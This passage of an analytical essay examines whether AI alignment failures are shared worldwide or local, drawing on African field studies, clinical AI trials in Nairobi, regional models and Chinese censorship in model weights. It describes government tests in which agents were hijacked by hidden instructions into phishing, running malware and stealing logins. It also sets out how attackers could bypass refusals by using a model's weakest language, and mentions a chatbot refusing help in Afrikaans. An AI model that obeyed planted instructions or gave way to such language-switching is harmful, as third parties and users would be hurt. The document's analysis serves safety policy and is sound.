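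The example is a little artificial, since one fault is unlikely to destroy more than a country produces in a year. Suppose instead that the fault costs each country about 5.6 per cent of its annual output, which is 200 billion dollars for Britain and about 7 billion for Kenya. Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds for catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars, so only the British loss would count. Both losses would count under the group's own threshold of 5 per cent of GDP, which is about 40 million dollars for São Tomé and Príncipe, the African country with the smallest GDP. An evaluator who uses the companies' figure may never look for the Kenyan disaster, even though the fault is identical.

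Vulnerability does not by itself disprove the shared-failure claim, because removing a hazard completely would protect everyone, however weak their institutions. But most repairs are partial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinical assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 10 of every 1,000 answers. In a hospital, pharmacists catch 95 per cent of these, so 0.5 reach a patient. In a clinic with no pharmacist, all 10 do. If the developer removes four fifths of the errors, the figures fall to 0.1 in the hospital and 2 in the clinic. The risk falls by the same proportion in both places, and the clinic's patients gain more, but they still face four times the risk that the hospital's patients faced before the repair.

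Hiring a pharmacist would have reduced the clinic's figure from 10 to 0.5 without any change to the model, but that is often unrealistic. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, according to the figures Ireri and colleagues cite, while the World Health Organization says universal health coverage requires 4.45.

### Extra work for users in Kenya and Nigeria

Ordinary users face smaller difficulties much more often. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 282 AI chat users in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. "Alignment debt" is their name for the work people do to make up for a system that does not fit their circumstances. Respondents ticked the problems or concerns they had with AI tools, and the researchers sorted the answers of 385 people into four groups.

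About 52 per cent reported a cultural or linguistic problem, most often a tool that misunderstood their accent or language. Forty-three per cent had trouble with slow answers or weak internet, 34 per cent with wrong or unsourced answers, and 14 per cent with writing prompts that the tool could understand.

The first and third of these figures were similar in the two countries. Connection problems were more common in Kenya (47.0 per cent against 33.9), as was difficulty with prompts (17.4 against 6.1). The researchers take this as a warning against treating Africa as one place. The difference in connection problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made four comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and this difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction. The Kenyan respondents were also younger.

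Developers could fix some of these problems in every country at once. For example, about 19 per cent of respondents complained that answers did not include sources or reasoning. Better recognition of Kenyan accents would also require a change to the model, but it might do little for Nigerians. Changing a model's answers would not help someone without a signal, but a compact version that runs on a phone would, and it would be just as useful in a remote part of Scotland. Oyemike and colleagues doubt that companies will build such features unprompted, since the people who need them most bring in little revenue.

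Poor internet connections may also make a model's mistakes more dangerous. Most respondents checked AI answers against another source, but those with connection problems were slightly less likely to (80.7 per cent against 87.2). The gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, a wrong answer is more likely to mislead someone who can't afford the data to check it.

The survey did not include a rich country, and young people in London also complain about wrong answers and slow tools, so the results can't show how much of this burden is specific to Africa. They probably understate the burden in Kenya and Nigeria as a whole, because the researchers recruited online and 95 per cent of respondents were under 35.

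### Thirty teachers in three places

A smaller study does compare Africa with richer places. In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten schoolteachers in each of South Africa, Taiwan and the United States, all frequent users of AI. For each task, the researchers asked how much work the teacher had put in and whether the result was usable.

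Some tasks went well in all three places. Twenty of the 30 teachers said they got ideas for class activities that needed hardly any editing. Test questions took more work everywhere. One American teacher found them too easy for high-school pupils, while another, who taught children with special needs, got algebra for her third graders. The tools lacked information about the pupils, a shared problem even though each teacher had to supply different information to solve it.

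Failures caused by missing languages or traditions were much less evenly spread. Seven teachers in South Africa described them, but only one in Taiwan and none in the United States. When a teacher of Sepedi, an official language of South Africa, asked ChatGPT for explanations in Sepedi, the answers were ungrammatical and sometimes in Sesotho, a related language. A kindergarten teacher in Taiwan wanted to explain two versions of an indigenous dish of raw meat marinated with millet, but ChatGPT could not describe the difference. The researchers searched for the names of the dishes and found almost nothing, since people usually learn such things from village elders.

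Changing the model could fix both failures, but each would need a different change. Training on Sepedi text would teach a model nothing about the Taiwanese dish, and somebody would have to talk to the elders before a developer had anything to train on. This is fairly good evidence for separability, at least where a model fails because it lacks knowledge.

Rules limited how two teachers could use AI. A Taiwanese teacher found that ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from mainland China, declined to answer some questions about Taiwan. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the product's content policy, so the model may have behaved as its developer intended. Changing the model to satisfy the teacher would presumably break that policy, which makes this a case of two groups wanting opposite answers. The other teacher worked at a Texas school that had banned AI, a barrier that no change to a model could remove.

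The numbers are too small to estimate rates from, and the researchers chose teachers who were interested in the cultural side of AI. But the interviews show that how well AI tools suit a single person can vary a great deal. One South African science teacher described five of the study's six kinds of experience, from messages that needed little editing to a local language that the tools could not handle. Judgments about where AI works are therefore crude when made for a whole country, and even more so for a continent.

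### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, provides better evidence of how much depends on the institution. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but may then ignore it.

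*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of the clinical officers, who first had about a month to get used to it. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated 5,666 of the visits from the written records. The table shows how many fewer errors the officers with the tool made than their colleagues.

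| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

In the first month, officers left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to about 20 per cent, but stayed near 40 per cent among officers who could not see the tool running. Penda had also made the software faster and rewritten its instructions so that it stopped asking for tests the clinics could not perform.

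The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so changes in the clinics and the surrounding software probably explain most of the improvement. This supports Orembo's point that the same model can have different effects in different settings. But the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and the benefit for ordering tests did not grow. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

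A second, more independent trial was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Reviewers judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, though.

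An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from this trial and found the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases and disregarded it in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. A better model could improve the other 8 per cent of the advice, but it would not make officers follow the rest. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

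Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and credits the AI tool with helping her catch a possible defect. She sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication. The same alert from the same model might have achieved nothing in a district with no specialist within reach.

Retraining GPT-4o in San Francisco would not have supplied the coaching, the specialist or the list of available tests. Some of Penda's lessons may still be useful elsewhere, since officers in other countries probably ignore alerts too. But Penda is a private, urban network that already had electronic records and regular audits, and a rural clinic with paper records could not run the tool in this form.

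### Mistranslated medicines

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out just before the Geneva meeting and contains the panel's first findings. According to Orembo, the panel found that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. It also warned that AI systems are least predictable in the low-resource settings where much of the global South lives.

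Orembo names no languages or systems and reports no error rates, so the example shows only that such mistakes occur. A patient who reads the prescription's language badly may not be able to spot a mistake, and a clinic with no bilingual nurse may not catch it either.

Orembo presents this as a deployment risk, but it fits her own category of model risk at least as well. The model produces the wrong word, and anyone could find the error in a laboratory by testing the model with a speaker of the language. Better data and retraining would protect speakers of that language wherever they live, including migrants in London, but would not necessarily correct the same term in another language. The case is therefore a good reason to add languages to the shared tests, which Guterres could accept without changing his position.

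### Harms that are not alignment failures

Ireri and colleagues could accept nearly all of this evidence and keep the shared-failure claim, since that claim covers only misalignment. A weak phone signal, a clinical officer's decision to ignore good advice and a ban on AI in a Texas school are not faults in a model's aims or behaviour. A credit-scoring system that rejects informal workers may be doing what the lender wants, in which case the fault lies in the lending policy.

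This reply is fair and removes much of the apparent conflict, but it works less well if alignment is defined to include the values of the people a system affects. Then the rejected workers count as much as the lender, and the system is misaligned with them. So whether the lending case is evidence against the shared-failure claim depends on a choice about whose intentions matter, which no field study can settle.

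Other cases combine a lack of skill with a failure of alignment. ChatGPT wrote bad Sepedi because its training data contained too little of the language. It also presented those answers as sound, an overconfidence similar to that of the assistant that invents a dose for a nurse. Training a model to flag answers that are likely to be wrong might help speakers of many languages at once.

A model that is honest about its limits in a local language can still leave teachers without a usable tool and a class without a lesson in that language. Meta AI came close to such honesty when a South African teacher wrote to it in Afrikaans. It began a reply, deleted it and said that it could not help. Xiao and colleagues report that such refusals led teachers to give up on local languages sooner than ChatGPT's faulty answers did.

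The narrow definition also creates a problem for those who rely on the claim. If alignment excludes weak signals, missing specialists and unfair lending rules, even a complete solution to alignment would leave these harms in place. A health ministry deciding between a grant for alignment research and another year of coaching for clinical officers would need to know how much harm comes from misalignment and how much from these other causes, which none of these studies measures.

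### Proposals for an African safety institute

Orembo wants the African Union to set up a regional institute that would test imported AI systems. Africa's 54 countries differ greatly in expertise and regulation, and few could build such a body alone. She would give civil society groups a central role, because they often hear of harm long before it appears in an official report. Kenya has already joined the international network of institutes and set up a supervised trial scheme for new AI applications at its Communications Authority.

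*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* made a similar proposal in August 2025, when no African country hosted a dedicated institute. It also called for public education about AI, a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and a policy centred on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock co-wrote both this paper and the one that makes the shared-failure claim. The two positions are compatible, since African institutions may be needed to find faults even if the faults are universal.

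A continental institute would be better suited to studying model risk than deployment risk. One set of tests in Swahili could serve several countries, and it makes sense to pool the few available experts. Studying what happens after deployment requires people in the particular clinic, school or welfare office. Ireri and colleagues suggest a way of dividing the work of estimating severe risks that could also be used here. AI specialists, who may be abroad, would estimate what a model can do, while African health officials and conflict analysts would estimate the consequences in their own countries.

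The institute would also need access to the models. Orembo notes that existing institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with the companies, and an African one would have no stronger claim. If it found a model translating antibiotics as insecticides, it could publish the error, but it would have to wait for the developer to fix a commercial model. Deployment failures are easier to act on. When Penda found that its officers were ignoring good advice, it changed their training and its own software within weeks, without needing OpenAI to retrain the model.

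## Separate models and rules for separate regions, and what crosses borders anyway

Even a well-funded African safety institute would mostly test systems that other people had built. Some governments and companies have tried to shape the systems themselves, by building a model for one region, adapting an assistant to one country, or making developers follow one state's political rules. In each case they changed some layers of the system and left others the same as elsewhere.

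### A model for Southeast Asia

AI Singapore, which receives government funding, develops open-weight models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a version that AI Singapore made from Nemotron 3, a family of models by the American chip company Nvidia.

The engineers changed the pre-training and fine-tuning but kept Nvidia's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (fragments of words). They continued the pre-training with 150 billion tokens for the smaller of two models and 33.5 billion for the larger, mixing regional languages with mathematics, code and English. They then fine-tuned both models on instructions in English and the region's languages. For part of this stage, a stronger Nvidia model supplied its own prediction at each token for the two models to learn from. Finally, the engineers merged each of their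 models with one that Nvidia had already fine-tuned.

The table gives the larger model's scores on AI Singapore's own tests, which adjust for guessing. The safety test checks whether a model can recognise requests and replies that are inappropriate in the local culture.

| Language | All tests, Nvidia's model | All tests, SEA-LION | Safety, Nvidia's model | Safety, SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
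| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The overall score rose in every language, but the safety score fell in Filipino and Indonesian and hardly changed in Vietnamese. A region is therefore a poor unit for safety work even when one team trains one model for all of it. The continued pre-training contained no Filipino, but the fine-tuning did, so the four-point rise in the overall Filipino score may have come from the fine-tuning rather than from transfer.

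### What retraining leaves underneath

Some people who build language tools for African communities complain that fine-tuning a Western-trained model on local data makes only superficial corrections, because the original training text still shapes the model's values. They would prefer models trained on local text from the start, though they accept that few research groups in poorer countries could pay for that.

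SEA-LION supports part of this complaint. Nvidia's tokenizer cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so the model handles these languages inefficiently, and the engineers conclude that more data cannot fully make up for this. Yet the Tamil score more than doubled with the same tokenizer, so retraining evidently changes much more than surface behavior, at least for skill.

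Values may be harder to change. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked roughly 25 models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China on behalf of Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. Some developers had fine-tuned versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family, to make them less favourable to the Chinese government. Several of these versions were less favourable, but the original lean could still show. Nobody has shown that Western values persist in the same way, but the mechanism would be the same.

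A regional developer also depends on its supplier. If Nvidia corrected a fault in Nemotron tomorrow, the existing SEA-LION models would keep it until AI Singapore retrained them. AI Singapore can change suppliers, though. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions made from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and according to *OpenSeal* (2026) the next generation used Gemma and Qwen. Each switch probably changed which faults the models inherited.

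### One assistant adapted to Estonia

OpenAI keeps more in common across regions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The policy does not specify whether OpenAI retrained the model, gave it new instructions or supplied it with Estonian documents.

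OpenAI offers countries a localised version of its global model, which it trains to follow the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. As of February, the Spec's "red lines" applied to every deployment, ruling out help with persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, for example. In ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a country's law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI has also promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

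This division is sensible for algebra or the dose of a drug, but it is harder to apply to history. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, an account that the Russian government disputes. Under OpenAI's policy, students in both countries should get the same facts in the same balance, so someone at OpenAI has to decide what counts as balanced. Tone can also change the substance of an answer. In the governments' joint tests, the politer Farsi refusals expressed only mild disagreement with denying girls an education.

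The promises about facts and disclosure cover only products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers. If a ministry builds its own service on an OpenAI model, the red lines still apply, but the ministry could presumably change the history lessons without telling anyone.

### China's political rules

The Chinese government's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The Washington Times (2025) reports that companies must teach their models to keep to "core socialist values". Realtid's Swedish article *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* cites a 2024 Axios report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that their models gave safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models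 should refuse. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Companies apply the rules both in training and in filters on their own services, as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows both by comparing how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer them. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the harmless requests but only 18 per cent of the China-critical ones, and the benchmark treats this drop as the model's own refusal.

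Outside politics, Chinese developers mostly use the same methods and architectures as developers elsewhere. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and other models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, but the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the difference.

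Liu and colleagues sent ten models the same political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same priority, with censors more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that criticised officials.

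If a model refuses to help organise a rally in Chengdu, its developer probably intended that, as with ERNIE Bot's refusal to answer some questions about Taiwan. Research on reward hacking, in Nairobi or anywhere else, would not resolve the conflict between the developer and users who want the model to help.

### Rules that travel with the model

A filter on Moonshot's service affects only people who use that service, but Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the weights is carried into every copy, including those that other developers fine-tune. Earlier research summarised in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model as well as in the company's service.

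In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. CAISI is not neutral, and its announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying that "American AI dominates". Still, Pan and Xu found a gap in the same direction using different questions.

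How much of a model's political content reaches users abroad depends on the language they use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured how often five models agreed with Communist Party talking points in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish company that downloaded the model would see very little of the censorship in Spanish, but its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter most of it.

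In Ozerov's results from October 2026, most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese, though the difference between languages was much larger in the Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced this pro-China lean. Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government, while some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, sometimes inserted official Chinese wording implying that Taiwan belongs to China. State-controlled media appear in training data everywhere, so a state's views can enter a foreign model even if nobody downloads a Chinese one.

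Studies differ on whether censorship survives distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a July 2026 test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for clients. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model, trained on its answers, answered that the evidence showed internment. CTGT found that the censorship did not always carry over. The two results concern different models and probably different training data, so both can be right.

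Much software now depends on Chinese open-weight models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Qwen and names Airbnb and Uber among its users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

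The shared-failure claim relies partly on the fact that a correction to a shared model can reach everyone who uses it. Chinese rules also reach foreign users through shared models, so work in one region can have worldwide effects, though not always ones that people elsewhere would choose. Open weights also spread faults more easily than repairs, because a company can quickly correct the model behind its own service but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

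### Laws and agents that reach abroad

A law can change products outside the place that passed it, because a company may find one worldwide version cheaper than several. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) give the example of the European Union's data protection law, GDPR, which they credit with a major influence on the internet and data, and through them on AI. They also give an example of a weak law affecting people abroad. American law requires little moderation of social media, and platforms that complied with it still contributed to attacks on minorities in Myanmar.

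China may provide the next example. Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "controllability", and argues that the government has not decided how to balance them. If the government restricted releases, developers like Rakuten could keep the copies they have but might need another supplier for their next model.

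Spillovers can also be useful. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that international rules on nuclear power, aviation and food often grew out of national ones. The Three Mile Island accident led first to American reforms and later contributed to standards elsewhere. The paper suggests that regional AI safety measures could similarly become building blocks for global ones. This is a modest but fairly well-supported argument for regional work, and it does not depend on all alignment failures having the same cause.

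AI agents can affect other countries more directly, because an agent with an email account or a login can contact people and use computers anywhere. CAISI tried to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents that ran on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents on leading American models. In these simulated tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A real agent working for a shop in Lagos could send phishing emails to people in Lisbon, who would have had no say in which model the shop used or which safety tests it had passed.

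### When each nation aligns AI with its own government

Hou and Green divide alignment into four levels: individuals and families, organisations, nations, and the world. They argue that work on one level alone can make the others worse, and compare this to a water balloon that bulges somewhere else when squeezed. In particular, they say, methods that only help nations to align their people with the government would strengthen oppressive states and increase misalignment globally.

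The Chinese experiments illustrate this worry, because a model that refuses to help with a rally in favour of the government protects the state's control over who may gather rather than what the public thinks. A better method for instilling chosen values would help such a state as much as anyone else. If Gabriel is right to doubt that AI will divide neatly by territory, those values could also affect people the state doesn't govern.

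The argument also applies to well-meaning governments, like those of the two countries disputing a shared river. Hou and Green imagine a future system with general intelligence that serves one country's values and does serious harm because those values conflict with another country's.

They make a good case that national alignment is not enough, but their alternative is mostly an aspiration. To avoid the danger, they want countries to agree on what it means for the whole world to flourish. Yet they concede that governing online content internationally is not feasible, and the surveys of what people want from AI give little reason to expect agreement on anything larger. Meanwhile, a country without its own AI industry has to either accept someone else's values or make a costly attempt to instil its own.

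### The best effort and the weakest one

Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. They used to assume that the amount available was the sum of what everybody contributed. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that this is only one possibility. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three countries, the amount X that all of them enjoy could be:

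- the sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- the best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- the weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

A cure for a disease is roughly a best-shot good, because the world needs only one that works. A dike around a low-lying island is roughly a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest point. Suppose three countries contribute efforts of 8, 5 and 1 (invented figures).

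| Kind of good | Amount now | If the strongest adds 2 | If the weakest adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Best shot | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rule also affects how willing people are to contribute. Anyone who expects someone else to do better has a reason to contribute nothing to a best-shot good, whereas holding back on a weakest-link good hurts the person who does it as well as everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding with the weakest link and the most with the best shot.

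A published training method resembles a best-shot good. Once somebody shows how to carry a model's safeguards from English into Bengali, any developer can use the method, and inventing it again adds little. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in robustness and formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended) in this category, and suggest concentrating resources on them. This gives a finance ministry in Nairobi a reason to let San Francisco pay for such research. The case for African work is strongest where it is likely to produce the best method, as with safeguards that hold when a model has seen very little text in a language. This reasoning applies only if the method is public, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments may keep safety advances secret because the same research often makes AI systems more capable.

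Containing dangerous systems is closer to a weakest-link problem. If one laboratory lets a dangerous model leak, or one country lets criminals run it undisturbed, careful laboratories elsewhere can't undo the harm. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want basic safety capacity and monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI. This makes regional work necessary even if San Francisco develops a better method, and gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for it. For now, though, the weakest point is probably among the few companies that train the most capable models, since almost none of that training happens in Africa. That would change if models powerful enough to be dangerous became free to download.

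A model's safeguards against global harms are only as strong as they are in its weakest language. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests in English, 50 per cent in Hausa and 40 per cent in Igala. Someone who knows this and has a translation tool will ask in Igala, so the model will refuse only 40 per cent of their requests. If a team in Kano raises the Hausa figure to 90, that person can still ask in Igala. If a team in Kogi State, where most Igala speakers live, raises only the Igala figure to 90, the person can switch to Hausa, where the model refuses 50 per cent. Raising both figures would bring the refusal rate to 90 per cent, unless the model were weaker in some other language.

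This weakens the repair reading of the claim, since one region's work may add nothing to the world's protection until others finish theirs. But attackers do not always find the weakest language. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that many goods shared between countries, including dikes and the control of computer viruses, fall between Hirshleifer's pure types. If protection against attacks on models does too, each repair would stop some attacks. The Hausa repair would also keep its full value for people in Kano whose neighbours might otherwise use the model against them.
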